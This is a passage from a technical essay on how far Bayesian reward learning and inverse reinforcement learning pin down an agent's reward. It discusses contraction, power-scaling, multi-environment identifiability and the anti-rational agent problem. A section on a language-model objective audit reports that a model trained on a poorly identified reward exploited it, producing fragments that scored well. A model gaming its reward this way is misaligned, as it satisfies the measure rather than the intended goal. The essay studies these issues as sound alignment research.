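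Contraction matches the data weight only when the distributions are Gaussian. An example where they are not is x, the reward for moves ending in the corridor's square 1, which the perfectly optimal robot never entered. With a uniform prior on x, the contraction is 0.70 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 0.75 for bounds of −10 and 10. Widening the bounds makes the estimated penalty about ten times as large, yet both contractions suggest that the demonstrations supplied most of the answer.

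The overlap in the last row of the table is the area that the prior and posterior curves share:

overlap = ∫ min( p(θ), p(θ | D) ) dθ

It is 100% if the data changed nothing and close to zero if they changed the distribution completely. *Population estimates of Bornean orang-utans using Bayesian analysis* gives a common rule of thumb, which treats a parameter as weakly identified if the overlap exceeds 35%. (*Using Bayesian evidence synthesis to quantify uncertainty in population trends* credits the threshold to Garrett and Zeger, but its wording puts the weak parameters below 0.35, which reverses the rule.)

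By this rule the punctuality weight narrowly fails, although nine tenths of the estimate comes from the data. If the best fit had agreed with the prior, the contraction would still be 0.9, but the overlap would be 50% and the weight would fail badly. When the centre doesn't move, the contraction has to reach about 0.96 before the overlap drops below 35%. *Ten quick tips to get you started with Bayesian statistics* makes the general point that a large overlap can simply mean that an informative prior was right, so overlap alone can't confirm that the data added nothing. For Gaussian weights, contraction is the better measure.

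### Raising the prior to a power

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test that changes the prior and the likelihood separately. The test replaces the prior p(θ) with p(θ)^α, where α is close to 1, and measures how the posterior changes, then does the same with the likelihood. An α above 1 strengthens the component and an α below 1 weakens it. Scaling a Gaussian prior this way multiplies its standard deviation by 1/√α, and scaling the likelihood is roughly like having more or fewer observations.

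The method reweights existing posterior samples instead of refitting the model, so it takes little enough computation to run on every parameter. Weighting each sample by p(θ)^(α − 1) approximates the posterior under the altered prior, and weighting by the likelihood raised to the same power approximates the posterior under an altered likelihood.

Doubling is a larger change than Kallioinen and colleagues make in practice, but it shows the patterns clearly.

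| | Punctuality | Flowerbed | Shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 1.9 ± 0.32 | −2 ± 0.71 | −1 ± 1 |
| With α = 2 on the prior | 1.82 ± 0.30 | −1.67 ± 0.58 | −1 ± 0.71 |
| With α = 2 on the choices | 1.95 ± 0.23 | −2.33 ± 0.58 | −1 ± 1 |

The means respond to the prior exactly as they do when a researcher varies λ, so the shed's mean doesn't move. But Kallioinen and colleagues compare whole distributions, and the shed's distribution gets narrower. This distribution responds to the prior but not to the choices, which is the pattern they associate with uninformative data. A researcher who varied λ and recorded only the estimates would miss this.

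They measure sensitivity as the rate at which the posterior changes as α doubles or halves. They flag values of 0.05 or more, which for a standard Gaussian means a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. In one example, they predicted people's body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the wrist coefficient had a prior sensitivity of 0.12. Wrists vary much less than waists, so the wrist coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect, and the prior was shrinking it. After they rescaled the priors, the estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86.

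Another example used measurements of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit banknotes. The measurements separated the two groups perfectly, so the best-fitting coefficients were infinite, as they are for a person who always avoids the flowerbed. Every coefficient was sensitive to the prior, and Kallioinen and colleagues point out that this would be true whatever prior they chose.

Power-scaling can't detect the influence of a uniform prior. Raising a constant to a power gives another constant, so the uniform prior on x in the corridor would show zero sensitivity even though its bounds affect the result. Power-scaling also can't move a prior sideways, so it doesn't replace changing the reference reward. When several parameters depend on each other, it works better on combinations of them, such as the sum and difference of the school and bridge weights.

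### When the prior and the data disagree

Kallioinen and colleagues suspect a prior-data conflict when a parameter responds to both the prior and the data. In such a conflict, an informative prior disagrees with the data, and the data aren't strong enough to dominate it. The flowerbed weight fits this pattern, since strengthening the prior moves it towards −1 and strengthening the choices moves it towards −3.

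A more direct check is to ask how surprising the data would be if the prior were right. In the Gaussian case, the best-fitting value θ̂ should then lie around the reference θ₀ with a variance that combines the prior's uncertainty and the noise in the data:

z = (θ̂ − θ₀)/√(1/λ + 1/h)

For λ = 1, this gives z = 0.95 for punctuality and −1.41 for the flowerbed. Neither value is unusual, so the flowerbed's sensitivity reflects weak data and a moderately strong prior more than any real conflict between the two. With λ = 100, z for punctuality rises to 2.87, and a value that extreme would occur about once in 250 times if the prior were right. The estimate hardly shows this conflict, because such a strong prior keeps it at 1.08.

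For the shed, h and z are both zero whatever the reference is, so a researcher could set the reference to +50 and no check on these choices would detect a problem. Passing a conflict test is therefore evidence about the prior only where the data have some curvature.

### Learning about sheds from flowerbeds

These examples all treat the weights as independent in the prior. A researcher might instead expect people who dislike routes over flowerbeds to dislike routes through sheds as well, and give the two weights a prior correlation of 0.8. Each weight still has a prior mean of −1 and a variance of 1. The same choices now move the mean of the shed's weight from −1 to −1.8 and reduce its variance to 0.68, a contraction of 0.32, although nobody has compared two routes that differ in the shed. With a correlation of −0.8, the mean would move to −0.2.

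*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) studies models that the data don't fully determine. A Bayesian can always analyse such a model if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but there is "no Bayesian free lunch", meaning that some quantities in the model have the same distribution before and after the data. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, one such quantity is the shed's weight minus 0.8 times the flowerbed's, which has a mean of −0.2 and a variance of 0.36 both before and after.

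This can be reasonable. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense even when the data alone can't identify it. A researcher with good evidence that the two dislikes go together should use that evidence. But someone who doubts the correlation has learned nothing about sheds from these choices, and the figure of 0.32 doesn't show this.

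Independent priors don't fully prevent the problem. *Practical identifiability in the frame of nonlinear mixed effects models*, a paper on modelling blood-cell production, notes that an unidentifiable parameter with an independent prior is sure to keep that prior only if the allowed range of each parameter also doesn't depend on the others. Rules that fix a reward's scale often break this condition. Suppose the weights for the flowerbed and the shed must both be negative, their sizes can total at most 4, and all allowed pairs are equally likely. If the choices show that the flowerbed's weight is −3, the shed's must lie between −1 and 0. Its mean changes from −1.33 to −0.5 and its contraction is 0.91, slightly higher than for punctuality in the original example.

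Economists ran into this problem when they began to estimate large models of the economy with Bayesian methods. They commonly compared each parameter's posterior with its prior and took a difference as a sign of identification. *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models* (Koop, Pesaran and Smith, 2011) shows that an unidentified parameter's posterior can differ from its prior even when the priors are independent, and proposes two better indicators.

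The first measure draws on Poirier's work and requires some parameters that the researcher knows to be identified. The researcher takes the prior for the suspect parameter given the identified ones and averages it over the posterior for the identified ones. For the shed with a correlation of 0.8, this average has a mean of −1.8 and a variance of 0.68, exactly matching the shed's posterior. The choices therefore provided information about the shed only through the flowerbed.

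The second indicator is how quickly precision, the reciprocal of the variance, grows as a researcher simulates larger and larger datasets. For an identified parameter, it grows in proportion to the amount of data. For an unidentified one, it grows more slowly or stops. In the example with a correlation of 0.8:

| Comparisons about the flowerbed | Precision, flowerbed | Precision, shed |
|---|---|---|
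| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 2 | 1.47 |
| 220 | 11 | 2.39 |
| 2,200 | 101 | 2.73 |

The shed's precision never exceeds 2.78. This indicator would be easy to apply in reward learning, where researchers can usually simulate an agent. It would also work for the parameters whose ranges depend on each other.

Demonstrations have a similar limit. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *KD-BIRL* that, as demonstrations accumulate, the posterior of their Bayesian IRL method contracts only to the equivalence class of the true reward, meaning all the rewards that explain the behaviour as well as the true one does.

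### An audit of a language model's objective

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use contraction to examine what a language model has been trained to pursue. They first give models such as Llama-3.2-1B a known objective by training them with reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they then take a short completion from the trained model and one from the original model, and infer a reward under which the trained model's completion scores higher.

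This test is fairer than the one by Joselowitz and colleagues because its only label is which model wrote the text, not whether the text is toxic. The two papers share several authors. Bou and colleagues also repeat the audit with helpfulness as the planted objective.

The reward is linear,

r(o) = θ·φ(o),

where φ(o) is the average of a frozen language model's hidden states over the completion o, with each feature standardised. The prior on the weights θ is a Gaussian with a mean of zero and the same variance for every feature. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed temperature. The exact posterior has no simple form, so they approximate it with a separate Gaussian for each weight and no correlations between weights.

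They divide the pairs into five equal rounds. Each round's posterior is the prior for the next, and each fit takes 3,000 optimisation steps. After each round they record the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. Because the approximation has no correlations, this is the sum of the log variances.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant fell in every round. Accuracy on pairs improved, as did calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The median entropy of the model's predictions for pairs, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from about 0.2 in the first round to nearly zero by the third. Scores for single texts stayed much less certain, which Bou and colleagues attribute mostly to ambiguity in the texts themselves. Larger language models gave more accurate rewards.

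### What the log-determinant can show

In Bou and colleagues' model, a comparison never reduces the curvature. Once each fit has converged, the variances can therefore only fall, whatever the labels are, and the log-determinant cannot rise. Bou and colleagues nevertheless treat a steady fall in the log-determinant as concrete evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and say that a rise would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward.

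Replacing the person's choices with coin tosses would even increase contraction, because a comparison adds the most curvature when both choices are equally likely. With coin-toss labels, the delivery robot's contraction would be 0.96 for punctuality and 0.85 for the flowerbed, compared with 0.9 and 0.5 for the person's real choices. The higher values are correct in one sense, since coin tosses are good evidence of indifference. But contraction measures how much the data determined the reward, not whether the reward is the right one.

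The log-determinant also sums over directions, so it doesn't show where the contraction happened. Suppose two weights each have a prior variance of 1. If the data reduce the first variance to 0.01 and leave the second unchanged, the log-determinant falls by 4.6, even though the second weight still depends entirely on the prior. It falls by the same amount if the data reduce both variances to 0.1.

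A log-determinant totaled over thousands of features is easier to judge when divided by the number of features. In an appendix, Bou and colleagues report a log-determinant for Llama-3.2-1B of −196 with one round of inference and −897 with five, at nearly the same accuracy. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the model's hidden size as 2,048. If the reward has one weight for each hidden value, −897 works out to −0.44 per weight. The larger Llama-3.1-8B has a more negative total, −1,285, but it has 4,096 hidden values, so its figure is only −0.31 per weight.

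Bou and colleagues don't state the prior variance. If it was 1, a figure of −0.44 means a typical posterior variance of 0.65, a contraction of about 35%. But the same figure would result if 195 weights had shrunk to a variance of 0.01 and the other 1,853 had not changed.

### Why five rounds gave a lower figure than one

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or in five, so something else must explain the gap of 701 between the two log-determinants. The gap corresponds to variances about 29% lower in the five-round version, regardless of the prior variance.

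The single-round run may have used only one fifth of the pairs, but the paper doesn't specify this. With a prior variance of 1 and equal information about every weight, five times as many pairs would lower the log-determinant from −196 to about −830, close to the reported −897. More data would then explain most of the gap. But accuracy hardly changed, so the other four fifths of the pairs would have lowered the variances substantially without improving the predictions much.

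If the single-round run used all the pairs, a difference in evidence can't explain the gap. The most likely cause would be the optimisation, because five rounds take 15,000 steps and one takes 3,000. A fit that stops too early can leave the variances too close to their starting values. Running the single batch for 15,000 steps would test this.

The approximation is a bigger concern, though it probably doesn't explain the gap. In the quadratic picture, separate Gaussians give the same variances in one batch as in five, but they can make both figures much too low. If the choices add a curvature of 99 to each of the school and bridge weights, always through their sum, and λ is 1, the exact posterior variance of each weight is 0.50. The best approximation by separate Gaussians gives each weight a variance of 0.01, because that variance depends on how sharply the fit worsens when one weight changes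 and the other stays fixed.

The approximation thus gives a contraction of 0.99 for both weights and, worse, for their difference, although the choices contain no information about that difference. A robot that met a school without a bridge would be confident about a weight that came half from the prior. Hidden states have many correlated features, so the approximation has very likely overstated contraction in the audit too, to some extent. A full covariance matrix for 2,048 weights has only about four million entries, and computing it would show how large the overstatement is.

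A similar doubt applies to one of the audit's safeguards, its warning about unfamiliar inputs. Bou and colleagues find a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data, and conclude that the model can detect unfamiliar inputs. With separate Gaussians, the reward's variance is a weighted sum of the squared features. Under the prior alone, the weights in this sum are equal, so the variance already grows with the text's distance from the average training text. A prior-only run would probably have produced a strong correlation too. The warning may still be useful, but it isn't evidence of what the model learned from the data.

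### The retraining test

Bou and colleagues' best argument that the contraction is meaningful comes from training on the reward. They used reinforcement learning to train the original model on the average reward from each round's posterior, and compared the results with those from training on the toxicity classifier itself.

The model learned to exploit the first round's reward. Its completions avoided toxic words by collapsing into fragments such as "Edit. And", and its final toxicity was higher than with later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the text stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the classifier, averaged over five training runs. Bou and colleagues conclude that the first reward was poorly identified and that contraction made the later ones safe to train on.

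This is a much harder test than accuracy on held-out pairs. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the pairs, so it can expose errors that don't show up on held-out pairs. The rewards from the later rounds held up under this pressure, which makes them better rewards.

The link to contraction is weaker. Training used only the posterior's mean, so the variances had no direct effect on the result. The later means came from more pairs and more optimisation steps, and an ordinary reward model without variances might well have improved in the same way. The behaviour also changed mainly between the first and second rounds, while the log-determinant kept falling until the fifth.

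A reward can also pass the test even if the data left some directions undetermined. The prior's mean is zero, so a feature the pairs gave no information about would normally keep a weight of zero, and the model gains nothing by exploiting it. A weight based on a few noisy pairs is more dangerous, which may be why the first round's reward failed.

Bou and colleagues could test their interpretation by drawing several rewards from the posterior and training a model on each. If the data have removed most of the ambiguity, the models should behave alike. The draws would have to come from a posterior that keeps its correlations, because separate Gaussians could make the rewards agree in directions that the pairs did not determine.

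## When data can overrule the prior, and whether it matters if they cannot

Whether a direction is flat depends on the kind of data. More comparisons like the delivery robot's existing ones would provide no information about the shed, but twenty comparisons between routes that differ in the shed feature would raise the shed's data weight from 0 to about 0.8, if λ is 1 and the person's true weight is −1. Demonstrations are harder to target because the agent decides what to do, but a researcher can watch the agent in a different environment or watch another agent with the same reward.

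### A less patient robot

The corridor robot's moves fit both the goal reward and the shaped reward that only penalises moving left. Suppose a second robot has the same reward and temperature (0.1), but discounts later rewards more heavily, with γ at 0.5 instead of 0.9. The table gives the chance that each robot moves right.

| Square | γ = 0.9, either reward | γ = 0.5, goal reward | γ = 0.5, shaped reward |
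|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 78% | 69% |
| 2 | 85% | 98% | 85% |
| 3 | 87% | 99.9% | 87% |

Under the goal reward, a step to the left delays reaching the goal, and an impatient robot loses more from the delay. The shaped reward penalizes that step immediately by a fixed amount, so patience makes no difference. About fifty moves from square 2 would usually be enough to tell the two rewards apart. The observer must know how patient each robot is and that both have the same reward. The noise is also essential, because a perfectly optimal robot would move right in every case.

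Changing the layout can do the same for optimal agents. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y on the way. Moving the walls reveals that it also likes y, and that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent stays permanently in the square it chooses and γ is 0.9, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 shows that y is worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

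### How many environments are enough

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first is between rewards that produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. When rewards depend only on the state, such rewards differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it is harmless. The second kind comes from the choice of environment, and a researcher who can build any environment can remove it quickly.

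Their procedure first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite states. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair, which halves the number of candidates each time. Then, in every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward, 1 − α, on a scale from 0 to 1. Economists measure utility in much the same way. Because the procedure tests all the states at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 environments would be enough.

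Few researchers can send an agent from any state to any other, so Amin and Singh also tested a version of their method that can only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They measured the largest error on any square, which would be 10 for a guess of zero everywhere. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of many mazes and regularisation strengths. After 25 mazes, each picked to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible, it was 0.27. The lowest error with random mazes was 0.97. The method used a penalty on the absolute values of the rewards, which suits a reward that is mostly zero, but the penalty was the same throughout, so the improvement from maze to maze came from the data.

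Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for soft-optimal agents. Cao and colleagues had shown that one agent's policy leaves an arbitrary function v on the states undetermined. A second agent with the same reward adds a second unknown function, but the two expressions for the reward have to agree in every state and for every action:

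β log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s,a) v₁(s′) = β log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s,a) v₂(s′)

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. The two agents determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the equations have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of them are independent. The two corridor robots give 8 equations in 8 unknowns with rank 7, so they meet this condition. The rank depends only on the transition rules and the discount factors, so a researcher can calculate it before collecting any behavioural data.

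Rolland and colleagues prove that any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does, fails the test however many agents the researcher watches. For example, nobody's choices affect the weather, so adding a bonus for every sunny day to a person's reward doesn't change what the person does. Their choices can still reveal that they prefer sunny picnics to rainy ones.

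A reward that the data don't identify can still be good enough for a particular purpose. Rolland and colleagues studied a gridworld where random wind pushed the agent about. They found that the behaviour of four agents, each with a different wind distribution, never determined the reward, but any reward that fitted all four produced optimal behaviour under every other wind distribution they considered.

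They also show how an assumption can supply information that the data lack. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the equations had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, two firms' behaviour determined all three weights exactly, but only because the choice of features had already excluded every other explanation.

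### Environments that are almost the same

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each agent's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the condition can be badly misleading when the observer has only recordings of the agents' behavior.

Their example has two states, and the agent earns 1 for every step it spends in state 1. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second, one action in state 0 makes the agent slightly more likely to stay there. The two environments pass the rank test however small that effect is. But if the effect is one percentage point, γ is 0.9 and the temperature is 1, the agent picks the better action 50.2% of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward would pick the same action 49.8% of the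 time. Distinguishing the two agents with any confidence would take roughly 50,000 choices in state 0. A researcher with less data could easily recover the reward with its sign reversed, and a new agent trained on it would avoid state 1 whenever it could.

This is the problem of low curvature again. Each environment has its own set of flat directions, and a second environment helps only where its flat directions point elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two planes. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant is a flat direction everywhere. If the next angle is θ, and both agents are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then an agent trained on that reward in any new environment loses at most an amount proportional to

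ε̂ / sin²(θ/2).

Halving a small angle makes the guarantee about four times weaker. In the gridworld experiments, the agents faced winds from different directions, and stronger winds gave larger angles. With larger angles, the recovered rewards transferred better to a new wind direction and to a grid with the controls switched around.

They also prove that, for a single agent, a reward learned in one environment works approximately in others that are close to it, as measured by the largest principal angle. But part of the error bound depends only on that angle, so more demonstrations don't reduce it. Both guarantees are more useful as qualitative guides than as numerical bounds. With γ at 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, the constant in the first guarantee includes a factor of e²⁰, almost half a billion.

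### Acting on the whole feasible set

When no better data are available, a researcher can keep every reward that fits the data instead of picking one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, then choose the action or answer whose worst-case loss over that set is smallest. They also report this worst-case loss, which indicates whether the data are informative enough for the purpose.

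In one illustration, an imaginary Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road, and the aim is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback about her preferences narrow the answer to between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas a reward picked arbitrarily from those consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish that Alice prefers steering right at all, and a single recovered reward would have hidden that uncertainty.

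The robust approach still needs a prior, because something has to limit how extreme the rewards can be. Suppose the delivery robot can save time worth 0.5 by driving through the shed, and the researcher knows only that the shed's weight lies between −5 and 5. For planning, Lazzati and Metelli define the loss as regret, the shortfall from the best possible choice. Avoiding the shed could lead to a regret of 5.5, if the weight is 5, and driving through it could lead to a regret of 4.5, if the weight is −5. The robust robot therefore drives through the shed, or does so 55% of the time if it can randomise. With bounds of −5 and 0, which assume that nobody values having a robot drive through their shed, the regret from avoiding it is at most 0.5, so the robot stays out.

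### The anti-rational agent

Every method so far has assumed that agents tend to do what is good for them by their own standards. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals without this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour p(R) has to infer both R and p.

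The corridor robot's steady progress to the right has several explanations.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for entering square 4 | Picks the best move |
| −1 for entering square 4 | Picks the worst move |
| 1 for each move that the robot in fact makes | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| 0 everywhere | Moves right whatever the reward is |

The robot in the second row is anti-rational. It hates square 4 and reliably does what it most wants to avoid. Mindermann and Armstrong define the negative planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the pair (−p, −R) always behaves exactly like (p, R). The two minus signs cancel in every environment, so changing the walls, the wind or the discount factor makes no difference. In the Boltzmann formula, the anti-rational agent has a negative temperature. Reversing the signs of both Q and β leaves every probability unchanged, and the same is true of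 the Bradley–Terry formula with a temperature.

Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a machine adopts on a person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

Preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when too many hypotheses fit, does not help here. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Any program for a sensible pair can also compute the behaviour, and a few more instructions turn that behaviour into the third or fourth row of the table. Those explanations are therefore always close to the simplest possible. Turning a sensible pair into its negative takes only two minus signs. The squared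 penalty towards zero does not help either, since it is the same for R and −R.

Two pairs that are close in complexity can still have very different prior probabilities. If the minus signs added ten bits to the program, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would favour the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and in some languages the negative pair would be shorter. Simplicity alone can't justify choosing a language that favours the sensible pair.

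Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they would pay for chocolate. People disagree about what counts as a bias, and change their own minds about it, so behaviour alone doesn't seem to settle which parts of it come from biases and which from desires. This argument is weaker because it shows only that a sensible account is long. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to generate it might still be through desires and a flawed planner. Reasoning like theirs could also be used to doubt that simplicity helps physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions. The problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

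### Assumptions that settle the sign

The most common solution is to assume that people are nearly rational. Even the weak assumption that people choose what they prefer more often than not makes the temperature positive and excludes the anti-rational agent. Shah and colleagues made a stronger assumption when they initialized their planner to be optimal. Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of planner a promising first attempt. But if the method assumes too much rationality, it will infer that a person who keeps putting off a dentist's appointment wants bad teeth.

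If we know a person's reward on some tasks, we can use their behavior on those tasks to learn how they plan. For example, if we know that someone wants to win at chess, their moves show what kinds of mistakes they make, and we can look for the same mistakes on tasks where we don't know their aims. We could also recognize an anti-rational player, because they would lose on purpose. This approach works only if the person plans in much the same way on both kinds of task. We also have to learn what chess players want from some source other than their moves.

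People's statements about what they want, their regrets and studies of their brains are also evidence of their preferences. This evidence still needs interpretation, since an anti-rational speaker might describe the opposite of what they want. In an online discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete model of the human brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a function that extracts preferences and biases from the model.

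Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions that can't be learned from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. They hope that a few minimal ones would let data supply the rest. The theorem therefore doesn't support strong priors in general. One bit is enough to choose between the first and second rows of the table, although ruling out every degenerate explanation takes more.

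### When opinions merge

Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are subjective by saying that enough data make priors irrelevant. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result of this kind in 1962. If two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, their probabilities for everything that happens later become arbitrarily close, except on data streams to which both give zero probability.

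QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, illustrates this with a coin. A sceptic expects heads 11% of the time and an optimist 89%. After 600 flips, of which about 64% come up heads, their estimates are 63.5% and 64.7%. Merging on the whole future is slower. On a scale where 1 is complete disagreement, the distance between their predictions for all later flips has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. (The theorem strictly covers coins whose bias comes from one of the two priors, but a related result covers a coin with a fixed bias like this one.)

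Blackwell and Dubins's theorem shows that predictions of future data merge, but it doesn't show that estimates of the reward do. Suppose two researchers study the delivery robot's customer. One has a prior mean of −1 for the shed and the other +1, each with a standard deviation of 1 and independent of the other weights. As comparisons about punctuality and flowerbeds accumulate, the researchers' predictions for further comparisons of those kinds merge, but their estimates for the shed stay exactly 2 apart. The theorem still holds because the shed's weight doesn't affect those predictions. It would affect predictions about a choice between two routes that differed only in the shed. The first researcher would expect the customer to avoid the shed about 70% of the time, and the second about 30%.

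Data cannot overrule the prior in the case of the anti-rational agent, because both explanations give every observation the same probability. Whether someone starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the sensible explanation or with even odds, they will keep those odds however much data they see.

### Failed inference or reasonable belief

Some would call it a failed inference if a learned reward came mostly from the prior. By the standard of severe testing, a weight that the method would have returned whatever the person did isn't evidence about that person, even if the weight is correct. Two teams with different priors could publish opposite rewards that both fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would never expose the mistake. The usual practice of returning one reward from the feasible set makes this worse because, as Lazzati and Metelli complain, it gives no estimate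 of how large the error could be.

The opposing view is that some prior is unavoidable, so the only choice is between good and bad ones. Even a starting weight of zero assumes something about sheds, and inferring a preference from a choice already assumes a positive temperature. A well-founded prior also improves the estimate. If past customers' weights for the shed average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, then guessing −1 for a new customer has an average squared error of 1, and guessing 0 has an average squared error of 2. It would make no sense to discard that information just because this customer didn't mention sheds.

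That argument depends on the prior being well-founded. If customers' weights averaged +1, guessing −1 would give an average squared error of 5, while guessing 0 would still give 2. This customer's choices can't correct the prior in a flat direction, so it deserves weight there only when evidence from elsewhere, such as other customers, supports it. The prior is then a finding about a population, applied to one of its members.

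For a robot that has to act safely, the second view is more convincing. The robot must either enter the shed or stay out, and neither choice is neutral. A prior based on what most people want is better than an accidental zero, and symmetric bounds would have sent even the robust robot through the shed. But the robot still needs to know which weights are guesses, so that it can ask about the shed before entering. A reward model that outputs only −1 gives it no reason to ask, even though twenty answers would make most of the prior irrelevant.

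A claim to have discovered what an agent wants has to meet the first view's standard. Suppose a psychologist watches a mouse in a maze like the corridor and reports that it dislikes a corner it never enters. As with square 1 of the corridor, the recordings set only an upper limit, slightly above zero, on what the corner is worth. Even that limit assumes that the mouse plans well, which the psychologist can defend with evidence about how mice seek food. Good evidence that other mice dislike corners would justify expecting this one to dislike them too, but the psychologist would not have discovered that about this mouse. To test this mouse, the psychologist could move a wall so that the shortest route to the food runs through the corner, and see whether the mouse takes a longer one.
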